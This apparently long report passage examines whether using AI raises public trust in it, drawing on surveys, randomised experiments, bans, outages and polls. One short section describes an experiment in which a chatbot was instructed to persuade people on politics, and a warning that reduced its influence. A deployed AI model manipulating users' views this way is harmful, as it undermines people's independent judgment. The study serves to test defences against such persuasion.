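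Later researchers have randomised access to AI, but to study learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomised which students could use AI while they studied. The researchers tracked students' activity in the ChatGPT accounts they provided, then brought the students back about a week later for a test and an essay without AI. This design would also test whether using AI raises trust, and for how long, if researchers asked about trust at both sessions and again a month or two later.

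Such a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, if everyone did as asked. If a quarter of the comparison group used AI anyway and a quarter of the AI group never did, as in the Copilot trial, the groups' rates of use would differ by only 50 percentage points. The average difference in trust would then halve to 0.1 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 1,570 people in each group, compared with the 35 and 29 who remained at the end of the Copilot trial.

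## Does raising people's trust make them use AI more?

Raising people's trust in AI may not make them use it more. In surveys, people who trust a technology usually say they intend to use it, but when researchers in Denmark changed workers' beliefs about ChatGPT, those workers used it no more than others did.

### Models that put trust first

The standard theory of why people take up new tools is the *technology acceptance model* (Davis, 1989), in which people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Later researchers added trust to the model. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, tested one such version by surveying 312 American students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. In their version, people trust an assistant more if it is easy to use. That trust makes the assistant seem more useful and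 appealing, which leads them to intend to use it.

Choung and colleagues used a *path model*, a set of linked regressions, to estimate the size of each step. Across all routes from trust to intention, they estimated that one standard deviation more trust leads to 0.32 standard deviations more intention to use. In a second survey, which asked 640 US adults about smart technologies in general, the estimates were 0.42 for trust in what the technology can do and 0.36 for trust in its human-like qualities, such as goodwill and integrity.

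As in Hu's survey of Chinese students, the researchers chose the direction of each arrow and used the data only to estimate its strength. The model fitted the students' answers almost perfectly, but that is little evidence that the directions are right. Five variables have ten correlations between them, and the model explains them with nine arrows, so the fit tested only whether it could do without the tenth, a direct arrow from trust to intention. Another model could keep ease of use at the start and reverse all the other arrows, so that people who intend to use an assistant come to like it, then find it useful, and finally trust it. It would fit the data exactly as well, because it also has no direct arrow between trust and intention.

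It is plausible that use led to trust among the students, because 96% of them had already used a voice assistant. Attitudes that people held before ChatGPT existed avoid this problem. Choung and colleagues acknowledge that their paths are based on correlations, and that another study supported the opposite direction between trust and usefulness. They also measured intended use, not actual use.

### What Danish workers believed, and what they did

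Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, changed the beliefs of randomly chosen people and then asked what they had done. They worked with Statistics Denmark to invite about 100,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists, accountants and software developers, to take a survey that began in November 2023. About 29% answered.

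Each worker read six typical tasks from their occupation and judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average colleague needs for each without lowering quality. Then 6,016 randomly chosen workers saw their answers next to experts' ratings, with a sentence or two explaining each rating. Another 6,077 saw only a summary of their own answers. Both groups estimated how much time ChatGPT could save them personally and said whether they intended to use it for these tasks in the next two weeks. Two weeks later, 4,051 of them answered a follow-up survey about their beliefs and what they had used ChatGPT for.

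For the experts' ratings, Humlum and Vestergaard first had a language model rate the 66 tasks. They then rated every task themselves and agreed with the model each time. They also checked the ratings with industry specialists.

Suppose a journalist thinks ChatGPT could halve her time on one of the six tasks, while the experts say four. The gap is three tasks, or 50 percentage points. The information closed such gaps by about 15% on average, which would raise her estimate by 7.5 points. It also lowered all estimates by about 2 points, perhaps because workers thought the experts were too optimistic. Her estimate would rise by about 5 points, or a third of one task.

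The table separates the effects on beliefs from the effects on use. The last two rows show how much more the information changed use among workers who had underestimated ChatGPT on all six tasks than among those who had agreed with the experts.

| | All workers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap in beliefs that closed immediately | 15% | 22% | 9% |
| Share of the gap still closed two weeks later | 9% | 8% | 9% |
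| Effect on intended use (percentage points of tasks) | +1.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 |
| Effect on actual use over two weeks (percentage points of tasks) | −1.5 | +0.5 | −3.4 |

The changes in beliefs were statistically significant, and more than half of the overall change lasted two weeks. The only significant effect related to use was that women intended to use AI more, but their actual use did not rise. If Humlum and Vestergaard had measured only intentions, as many acceptance surveys do, they would have concluded that the information worked on women.

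However, the experiment could have missed a small effect. In the comparison group, workers whose ratings of ChatGPT were higher by all six tasks later used it for only about 10 percentage points more of their tasks. Among people who answered the follow-up, the information had moved beliefs by about 16% of that six-task difference. If the whole link between belief and use were causal, use should have risen by about 1.6 points. The estimate was a fall of 1.5 points, plus or minus 3.7 points, so a rise of 1.6 is still possible. Two weeks may also be too short for people to change how they work.

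Believing that ChatGPT saves time is also not quite the same as trusting it, though it comes close because the question was about saving time at equal quality. An accountant may think ChatGPT could draft a good audit report and still not trust it with a client's figures.

Even so, the survey gives another reason to doubt that low expectations keep most non-users away. Workers who had used ChatGPT thought it could halve their time on 32.6% of their tasks, compared with 30.6% for workers who had never used it. The groups differed more in how certain they were, with non-users unsure about 64% of their ratings and users unsure about 45%.

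### News stories and warnings

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, asked 1,491 US adults to read three short texts, one each on language, medicine and romance. A randomly chosen half read about AI, with texts on GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and companion chatbots. The rest read about other science, with texts on how babies learn language, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love.

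People trusted the AI advances less, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 1.22 for romance and 0.23 for medicine. In medicine, men trusted the two kinds of advance about equally, while women trusted the AI one about 0.35 standard deviations less.

Nikolova and Angrisani did not ask about trust before people read the texts, and no group read nothing. The experiment therefore shows that AI news inspires less trust than other science news, but not whether reading it raises or lowers a person's trust. The texts also differed in more than whether they were about AI. For example, a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner is a product, while the brain chemistry of love is a research finding. They did not measure use, so the results can't show whether people who trusted the medical algorithm more would be more willing to use one.

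*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

The warning cut the chatbot's influence on people's views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). That was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because one conversation rarely moves people far. General trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 2.4 points. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue worked no better than the general warning.

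So people became less willing to accept what a chatbot told them, but their general trust in AI barely changed. They may have distrusted this chatbot on this topic, which a question about AI in general would mostly miss. That would be a step towards calibrated trust if they remained open to accurate advice. The experiments can't show whether they did, because the chatbot was always instructed to persuade. They also can't show whether the warning would discourage people from using chatbots, since everyone had to talk to one.

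*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes another experiment that tried to raise trust. In it, 752 people judged job candidates, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. In some rounds they also knew how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, which the AI did not know. People trusted the AI more when they saw its reasoning, but made less use of what only they knew. Here too, everyone received the AI's advice, so the experiment measured how much people relied on it. We can't tell from it whether people who trusted the AI more would have sought its advice more often.

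### Showing people the errors

The oldest experiments on this question lowered people's confidence by letting them watch an algorithm make mistakes. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues called the result *algorithm aversion*. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well past applicants had done. Before any money was at stake, some saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus, which paid $1 for each accurate forecast out of ten.

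The model made better forecasts than the participants. Yet people who had seen its results were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat their own forecasts. Seeing its errors therefore changed what people relied on when money was at stake.

It is less certain that the loss of confidence caused the change in reliance. Dietvorst and colleagues asked about confidence only after people had chosen, so someone who had just rejected the model might have rated it lower to justify the choice. People also had to choose one forecaster for all ten rounds, so they couldn't use the model for some applicants and their own judgment for others.

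Recent experiments with generative AI show a milder reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, raising a diagram tool's error rate from 10% to 50% cut people's bids to use it by only about a fifth. People may have kept bidding because a tool that fails half the time can still be worth having if its failures are easy to see and do little harm.

In *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied drivers on a large Asian platform whose AI recommended where to go next. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, and they tended to imitate other drivers. Both habits may be reasonable for the driver, because the AI was designed to make the whole system efficient, while a driver cares about their own next fare.

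These studies found larger effects on behavior than the Danish one, probably for two reasons. People who watch a tool fail learn from their own experience, while the Danish workers only read what experts thought. The laboratory studies also removed nearly every other obstacle, since participants could choose the algorithm with one click, at no cost, and without an employer objecting.

### What stands between trust and use

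Danish workers faced many obstacles to using ChatGPT. Even those who had used it before intended to use it for only 36% of the tasks on which they thought it could halve their time, compared with 3% for those who had never used it.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers who saw a benefit in ChatGPT but didn't plan to use it what held them back. The most common reason was needing training (42%), followed by employer restrictions (36%). Fewer than 9% mentioned a fear of becoming redundant or of becoming dependent on the technology. Restrictions held back 61% of financial advisers but only 5% of teachers, who mostly said they needed training (66%). Raising a bank adviser's trust in ChatGPT would do little to increase their use of it if the bank has blocked it.

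Some people who say they need training may just be reluctant to try ChatGPT. It takes little skill to start using, and the share who said they needed training was about 12 percentage points lower among people who had tried it. In an earlier version of the study, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), 55% of workers signed up for a sheet of instructions on using ChatGPT in their own tasks, but only 18% clicked on it.

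In the published study, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, though they were about as optimistic about the time it could save. They were also more likely to say they needed training. Adjusting for workers' beliefs about time savings did not change the gap in use, which is hard to explain if beliefs drive most use.

Price probably played little part in whether Danish workers tried ChatGPT, because it had a free version. It may matter more for how much people use AI and which models they use, since only 6% paid for the better version.

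Habit is harder to measure. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers' estimates of how much time ChatGPT would save on a task had a correlation of 0.27 with their plans to use it, but only 0.19 with their past use. They suggest that people may keep to their usual routines even after their beliefs change. The woman with the headache might come to trust a chatbot on medicines and still ring her pharmacist out of habit.

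### Use without trust

Employers can also encourage AI use. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports on a survey of 25,000 Danish workers. By late 2024, about 40% of workers whose employers neither encouraged AI chatbots nor provided tools or training had used them at work, compared with 93% of those whose employers did all three. Daily use was 7% in the first group and 28% in the second.

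Employers did not adopt these policies at random. A company may buy chatbots because its staff already like them, and workers who like chatbots may choose companies that provide them. Employer support may also raise trust directly. But the 53-point gap is so much larger than any effect of the information that workplace policy probably influences use more than beliefs about time savings do.

When people are formally required to use AI, trust no longer decides whether they use it. They can then use it often while trusting it little, as was already the case among the engineers who used Copilot regularly, few of whom trusted its code. People may also use AI because the alternatives cost more, as some respondents to KFF's poll did.

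When people have to use AI, or have few alternatives, their trust still affects how they use it. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice (a correlation of 0.425). Those who trusted it less relied more on the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust and reliance could have influenced each other here, but the pattern fits the randomized experiments on warnings and on showing the AI's reasoning. If an employer already requires staff to use AI, persuading them to trust it may make them check it less without making them use it more.

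People may also use AI without deciding to, because it is built into other products. Google, for example, puts an AI-written summary above many of its search results, so someone who looks up ibuprofen may read one. As more people encounter AI in their search engine, trust should become a weaker predictor of who uses it, as the Reuters Institute found it to be for news on social media. Raising searchers' trust wouldn't change how often they see these summaries, but it might change how often they read no further.

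## What did ChatGPT's launch and other outside events reveal?

In spring 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Danish researchers asked people whether the benefits of using AI in health care outweigh the risks. In 2024 they asked the same people again, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. Nobody could have used ChatGPT at the time of the first survey, so those answers show what later users thought before it could influence them.

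### The gap came first

Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, analysed the answers of 5,899 people, of whom 1,195 had tried ChatGPT by 2024.

| Answer | Later users, 2022 | Later users, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | Non-users, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 61.5% | 55.7% | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| Benefits equal risks | 16.9% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
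| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Don't know | 18.9% | 17.2% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

Before ChatGPT launched, 62% of the people who would go on to try it saw net benefits in AI, compared with 35% of those who would not. The share then fell by 5.8 points in both groups, so the gap stayed at 26 points. In this panel, selection accounts for the whole gap.

If users and non-users would otherwise have changed by the same amount, trying ChatGPT had an average effect of about zero on this answer, with a margin of error of roughly 3.4 points either way. Isaksen and colleagues write that the negative trend was less pronounced among users. Users did lose a smaller proportion of their optimists than non-users did (9% against 16%), but the share who saw mainly risks rose slightly more among users.

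### The people who were unsure

The best evidence for an effect of use comes from the 2,236 people who answered "don't know" in 2022. By 2024, 29% of those who had tried ChatGPT had moved to "benefits", compared with 14% of those who had not. After Isaksen and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of moving to "benefits" rather than staying unsure were 3.21 times as high among users (95% confidence interval 2.34 to 4.40).

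The researchers had expected this. Some patients who advise their diabetes clinic had said that ChatGPT impressed them and that they changed their minds about AI after first using it, so the researchers predicted that ChatGPT would matter most to people without a firm view.

Selection could produce the same pattern, though, because a single answer is only a rough measure of what someone thinks. People who later became users leaned towards AI more than non-users did, so more of their "don't knows" probably came from people who were unsure that day and would return to answering "benefits" whether or not they used a chatbot.

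Running the comparison backwards gives a rough check, similar to the one that Sorjonen, Melin and Melin recommend for panel data:

- **Forwards:** Among everyone who did not choose "benefits" in 2022, 32% of later users and 17% of non-users chose it in 2024. The odds ratio is 2.3.
- **Backwards:** Among everyone who did not choose "benefits" in 2024, 41% of users and 24% of non-users had chosen it in 2022. The odds ratio is 2.2.

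The forward and backward ratios are almost the same. If using ChatGPT had pushed people towards "benefits", the forward ratio should be clearly larger. But the check uses raw figures and groups people who were unsure with those who had chosen "equal" or "risks", so it could miss an effect limited to the unsure.

Isaksen and colleagues also could not adjust for people's interest in technology, their use of other AI tools or the news they followed, because they had not measured these. They recorded people who had never heard of AI in 2022 as "don't know". These people were probably less likely both to try ChatGPT and to have formed a good opinion of medical AI two years later. Background matters a great deal here. Among the unsure, the odds of moving to "benefits" were eight times as high for people with more than 15 years of education as for those with under ten.

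Using ChatGPT did little to change the views of people who already had an opinion. Among those who thought in 2022 that benefits and risks were equal, users were no more likely than non-users to move to "benefits" (odds ratio 1.02). Among those who already saw net benefits, 71% of users still did in 2024, compared with 52% of non-users, mostly because fewer users moved to "equal" or "don't know". Users were about as likely as non-users to switch to "risks". So people who tried ChatGPT were more likely to have an opinion and keep it. In the unweighted analysis, unsure people who tried ChatGPT were also more likely to move to "risks" (odds ratio 2.35), but the odds ratio fell to 1.40 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers weighted the sample to match the local population.

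### What "use" and "trust" meant in Denmark

Only 155 of the 1,195 users, or 13%, used ChatGPT often. The rest had "tried it", which could mean asking it a single question. The panel therefore shows little about heavy users, and limited use may be one reason the gap did not change.

The Danish panel's question was also about AI in health care, which covers software that reads scans as well as chatbots. A woman could come to trust ChatGPT's answers about ibuprofen without changing her view of an algorithm in a hospital. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found that exposure to a chatbot can shift people's immediate attitudes without necessarily changing their view of AI more broadly. The panel could easily have missed a rise in trust in ChatGPT.

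The study's participants were also unusual. Their average age was 65, about half had diabetes, and they made up fewer than 7% of the 90,854 people the researchers originally invited. Weighting can correct for differences in age and education, but not for whatever makes someone willing to answer questionnaires for four years.

### Before and after in Switzerland

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) also reports Swiss surveys from before and after the launch, with 1,514 respondents in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven decisions, including spotting fake news, pricing insurance, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners.

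Averaged over the seven cases, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, and the share of respondents who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in most cases, but the paper gives the number of significant declines as five in the text and four in the caption to its main chart.

These surveys cannot show whether using ChatGPT changed anyone's mind, because the researchers questioned different people each time and asked about ChatGPT only in the second survey, when 45% had tried it and 15% used it regularly. If bad news about AI had made an extra 10 in every 100 people reject it outright, but trying ChatGPT had stopped 8 in every 100 users from doing so, the overall rise would be 10 − 0.45 × 8, or 6.4 points, about what Baumann and colleagues found. About the same rise could occur if use had no effect and the news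 had a smaller one, or if a bad experience with ChatGPT led 14 in every 100 users to reject AI and nobody else changed.

News coverage is a plausible cause. AI's share of Swiss news tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about invented answers and bias made people more sceptical. People may also have come to understand "AI" differently. The questionnaire defined it with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, but by 2023 many people probably had a chatbot in mind.

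University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable while less educated people became more critical. Using ChatGPT might have helped keep graduates' views stable, since Danish users were better educated than non-users, but graduates may also read different news. The Danish panel helps a little in judging these explanations. Users' and non-users' opinions fell by the same amount, so whatever lowered them probably reached both groups.

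Politics can also change attitudes toward AI. *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare* (Rader, Gertz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed separate samples of about 3,100 US adults in May 2023 and November 2025. Overall comfort with AI-led primary care hardly changed, but it fell by 9 points among Democrats and rose by 5 among Republicans. Growing experience with AI may not explain the Republican increase, since Democrats lived through the same two and a half years and became less comfortable.

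### Bans and outages

After ChatGPT launched, people chose whether to use it. Several other events come closer to a natural experiment, but hardly anyone measured trust when they happened.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, from 31 March to 28 April 2023, is the best-known outside event. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator acted to uphold privacy law, not for economic reasons. According to a summary from Washington University in St. Louis (2023), they used the ban to compare the stock market value of Italian firms. Nobody appears to have surveyed Italians' trust in ChatGPT before and during the ban.

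Even a well-timed survey would have been hard to interpret, because the regulator's privacy concerns were themselves a reason to distrust OpenAI. The company blocked Italian internet addresses, but people could get around the block with a virtual private network, and the most committed users were probably the most likely to do so.

Outages come with no such official warning. According to the OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026), ChatGPT failed on 19 July 2026 for users in Ukraine, the US, Europe, India and Japan. The working paper *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* treats an earlier outage, in December 2024, as a natural experiment on people's reliance on AI. Its evidence is Reddit discussion, and the people who post about an outage are mostly those who missed the service. Their posts can show how dependent some users feel, but not whether their trust changed.

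A chatbot outage reaches every country at once, but at different times of day. An outage during European office hours would interrupt work in Berlin and go mostly unnoticed in Tokyo, so researchers who already had a panel running in both cities could compare them. But a few hours without a chatbot barely changes how much someone uses it in a year, and the failure itself is a reason to trust it less.

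### Rollouts and free subscriptions

When employers introduce AI, they change people's use of it for much longer than an outage does. Isaksen and colleagues cite a study of emergency radiology staff who felt less uncertain about AI, and saw more benefit in it, after their hospital introduced it. The study measured attitudes before and after the change, which most studies of workplace AI don't do. But without a similar department that had not yet received the software, its results could also reflect a general change in opinion. A staggered rollout would provide that comparison if the order of offices depended on something unrelated to staff attitudes, such as licence dates. If keen managers volunteer their teams first, the early offices will differ from the late ones before anyone uses the software.

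Estonia is running something close to a staggered national rollout. Its AI Leap programme gave every upper secondary teacher free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025. By March 2026, 71% of the teachers had activated their accounts, up from 59% in December, according to Apolitical, a learning platform for public officials. Vocational schools and new 10th-graders were due to join in September 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

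So teachers and students in vocational schools could have served as a comparison group for a year, but the published figures cover activated accounts, not trust. By the programme's own figures in Euronews (2026), 64–90% of Estonian students already used AI tools before it began, so free access may have changed their use less than the programme's size suggests. For most of them, the subscription probably meant a better chatbot or different habits. Vocational students also differ from those in academic schools, so researchers would need to know how both groups' trust was changing before the programme began.

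### Robotaxis, city by city

Self-driving taxis are a different kind of AI, but more pollsters have asked about people's trust in them, and the cars have reached some cities years before others. The market research firm JD Power surveyed 3,773 US consumers for *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024). Among people who had ridden in a robotaxi, 76% were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 34% of people who lived in a robotaxi city and had seen the cars but not ridden in one, and 20% of the general population. JD Power treats these figures as evidence that experience drives trust.

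The 56-point gap between riders and the general population has two parts. Riders and non-riders in the same cities differ by 42 points, and much of that could be selection, since people choose whether to ride. The other 14 points are the difference between non-riders in robotaxi cities and the general population, which riding can't explain. Seeing the cars every day might explain it, and so might the choice of cities, because companies tend to launch where they expect people to welcome them.

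GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) reports that support for self-driving cars in San Francisco rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF, a local advocacy group, credits growing familiarity, among other things. But the first poll followed several high-profile incidents, particularly with the company Cruise, so support may have started from a temporary low. Polls in both years in a similar city without robotaxis would have shown how much support rose without them.

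Los Angeles has no survey data from before its driverless car service opened to the public in November 2024. The University of Southern California first asked residents about driverless cars in 2026, LAist reports. By then 5% of residents had used one in the past year, and 9% considered the cars safe from crashes, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

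With only 5% of residents riding, a city launch is also a poor test of how use affects trust. If riding raised a person's trust by 10 points out of 100, the city's average would rise by only half a point. Detecting that would take around 40,000 people in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. A much larger change in the average would have to come mainly from people who had only seen the cars or read about them.

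### A study that would work

A large employer could run the missing study while introducing a chatbot it already planned to buy. For example, an employer with 200 offices that cannot set them all up at once could randomly choose 100 to get the chatbot first. It would tell every office on the same day that the chatbot is coming, so that its endorsement reaches everyone. Researchers would ask all staff how much they trust the chatbot's answers before the announcement, then three and six months later, and measure use from the chatbot's logs.

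Suppose average trust starts at 50 out of 100 both in offices that get a chatbot early and in those that get it late. After six months, it is 56 in the early offices and 53 in the late ones, where news and word of mouth have raised it before the chatbot arrives. By then, 70% of staff in the early offices use chatbots regularly, compared with 30% in the late ones, where staff use their own accounts. If getting the tool affects trust only through use, becoming a regular user raises trust by an average of (56 − 53) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 7.5 points.

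The researchers would have to compare whole offices, including people who ignored the chatbot or gave up on it. They would need many offices more than many staff, because colleagues talk to each other, and one glaring mistake could change how everyone on a floor sees the chatbot.

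## Why can use of AI rise while trust stays low?

Pollsters keep finding that use of AI grows while trust in it hardly changes. If using AI made people trust it, trust should be rising too, so these trends make a very large effect of use on trust unlikely. They could easily hide a moderate effect, though, so they don't fully support YouGov's conclusion, after surveying Britons in December 2025, that "exposure to AI has not built trust".

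### Three years of rising use

The best series on AI use comes from the Reuters Institute, which has asked the same questions of about 2,000 people per country each year since 2024. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, and its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway. The table combines the 2025 report with later figures from Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026), and a summary on the research-notes site fg-zettelkasten, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026).

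| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use it daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Use it weekly for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Comfortable with news made entirely by AI | – | 12% | 12% |
| Comfortable with news made mostly by AI, with human oversight | – | 21% | 19% |
| Comfortable with news made entirely by people | 58% | 62% | 67% |

Weekly use of AI almost tripled in two years, while comfort with AI-made news stayed about the same over the second year. The use figures cover the original six countries throughout, but the 2026 comfort figures average all nine. The Reuters Institute treats differences of 2 points or less as meaningless.

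Comfort with a machine-written news story is different from trust in a chatbot's answer, and the questions about trust have also changed. In 2025, 50% of people who had seen AI-written answers in a search engine trusted them. In 2026, according to Simon, the share who trusted AI answers was 75% among people who had asked AI factual questions, 76% among those who had wanted advice and 72% among those who had used it for news. This apparent rise compares different groups, because the people in the 2025 figure had seen AI answers that a search engine displayed, while those in the 2026 figures had chosen to ask AI. Results also vary by group within a single year. The 72% applies to people who get news from AI, while the Digital News Report's 44% (against 17% for non-users) covers everyone who uses chatbots, most of whom never ask them for news.

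The polling company Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries whether they agree with a broader set of statements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, gives the share who agreed with each one.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| AI products make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
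| I trust AI not to discriminate or show bias | – | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data | – | 50% | 47% | 48% |

The list of countries changed from year to year, so small shifts in the results mean little. But people seem to see more benefit in AI products than before, without trusting AI or its makers more. The engineers who tried GitHub Copilot for three weeks changed in much the same way.

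British opinion of AI may have worsened. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. But Ipsos found that the share of people in Great Britain who see more benefits than drawbacks rose by 5 points between 2022 and 2025. The surveys covered different periods, and Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, which people could like more even as they worry more about AI itself.

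Wording alone can change these figures a lot. The ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, also asked about risks and benefits in June 2026. Only 38% saw more risks and 13% more benefits, because 43% said the two were equal. In the King's College survey, at most 14% could have given a similar answer. Anyone who treated the two surveys as a trend could wrongly conclude that optimism had collapsed, when the difference was due entirely to the answer options.

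Workplace surveys rarely track both trust and use. Pew found that 21% of US workers use AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024, and that far more workers are worried than hopeful about where this is heading (The Next Web, 2026). In a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, included in the AI Index, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China and Nigeria, over 80% used it and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it and 40% to 48% trusted it. Trust is therefore higher in countries where use is higher, even though the two have not risen together over time. Lasting differences between countries, such as how far people expect technology to improve their lives, could explain why trust and use are linked across countries but not over time. The samples in some emerging economies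 also included too many educated city-dwellers.

### How averages can fall when nobody changes their mind

Average trust among users can fall as more people start using AI, even if nobody's opinion of it changes, because the new users may trust it less than the earlier ones.

| | People | Of whom trust AI | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 20 | 12 | Users | Users |
| Newcomers | 30 | 9 | Non-users | Users |
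| People who stay out | 50 | 7 | Non-users | Non-users |

In year 1, 12 of the 20 users trust AI (60%), as do 16 of the 80 non-users (20%). By year 2, 30 non-users have started using AI. Now 21 of the 50 users trust it (42%), as do 7 of the 50 non-users (14%). Trust has fallen by 18 percentage points among users and 6 among non-users, yet the total who trust AI is 28 of 100 in both years.

This is a composition effect. The newcomers trusted AI less than the early users did but more than the people who still didn't use it, so the newcomers' switch lowered average trust among both users and non-users. A company that surveyed only its users would see trust fall 18 points and might look for a fault in its product.

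Trust among users could fall even if using AI made people trust it more. Suppose using AI persuades 3 more of the 30 newcomers to trust it, so that 12 of them do. Trust among users would still fall from 60% to 48%, while trust among the whole public would rise from 28% to 31%.

For use of AI to rise while trust stays low, people with less trust have to start using it. They may do so if it becomes more useful or easier to get. In the learning example, the woman's brother had trust of 0.5 and needed 0.6 to start using the chatbot. If the chatbot becomes faster, or his phone comes with one, he may need only 0.4. He would then start using it even though his trust in it had not changed. The reasons people gave the Reuters Institute fit this account. Simon reports that 64% used AI because it gave faster or easier answers and 56% because they could converse with it. Only 21% said that its information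 was more reliable than what they could get elsewhere.

A composition effect like this could explain falling trust among users, but it cannot change the average for the whole public, because it only moves people between groups. It therefore cannot explain why the share of Britons who see more benefits than risks fell. Unless that fall came from differences between the two samples, some people changed their minds, as some must have between the Swiss surveys taken before and after ChatGPT's launch.

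### What else could be holding trust down

News of AI's harms probably explains worry about its effect on society better than it explains distrust of the tools. The Next Web reports that Meta and Microsoft cut 23,000 jobs between them on a single day in April, and that both cited investment in AI. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten of the UK public worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. But fear for one's job does not have to lower trust in a chatbot's answers. An accountant may be afraid of AI because she expects it to do her work well. The Ipsos figures are consistent with this, since nervousness jumped by 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose slightly.

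People may also distrust AI companies rather than the tools. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which distrust extended to the executives who promote AI. King's College London found that 42% of UK adults deliberately limit how much AI they use, most commonly because of concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%). Distrust of the companies would explain why three quarters of people who ask AI factual questions trust the answers while broader measures of trust stay low. It fits the 2026 Reuters Institute survey less well, because according to fg-zettelkasten, the public was optimistic about how AI companies will use AI. People were pessimistic about governments, politicians, social media and the news media, mainly because they consider them dishonest. Answers to questions about AI-made news may therefore reflect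 doubts about the news media that have little to do with AI.

People also use AI without choosing to. In the King's College survey, 70% said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, and Simon reports that 57% had seen AI answers or summaries in search results in the past week. Such exposure explains little of the growth in the table, because the weekly figure counts people who use tools such as ChatGPT. The tools counted do include Copilot and Meta AI, which their makers build into other products, so some of those users may not have gone looking for AI. The share who saw AI answers in search also grew very little, from 54% across six countries in 2025 to 57% across nine. Employers who require staff to use AI could explain more of the growth, but the Reuters Institute figures do not separate required use from voluntary use.

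Finally, users may be finding mistakes. According to YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, only one in nine people who use AI daily for factfinding say they have never met a "hallucination", an answer that the AI made up. Elena Simperl of King's College London argues in Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies* that people have used the tools "enough to know where they fall short". The 2026 Reuters Institute survey offers some support. Among people equally aware of AI tools, those who scored higher on a true-or-false test of AI knowledge used and trusted the tools slightly less. Knowledge of AI's limitations drove the difference, according to fg-zettelkasten. But people can also learn those limitations by reading, so the survey does not show that experience lowered anyone's trust.

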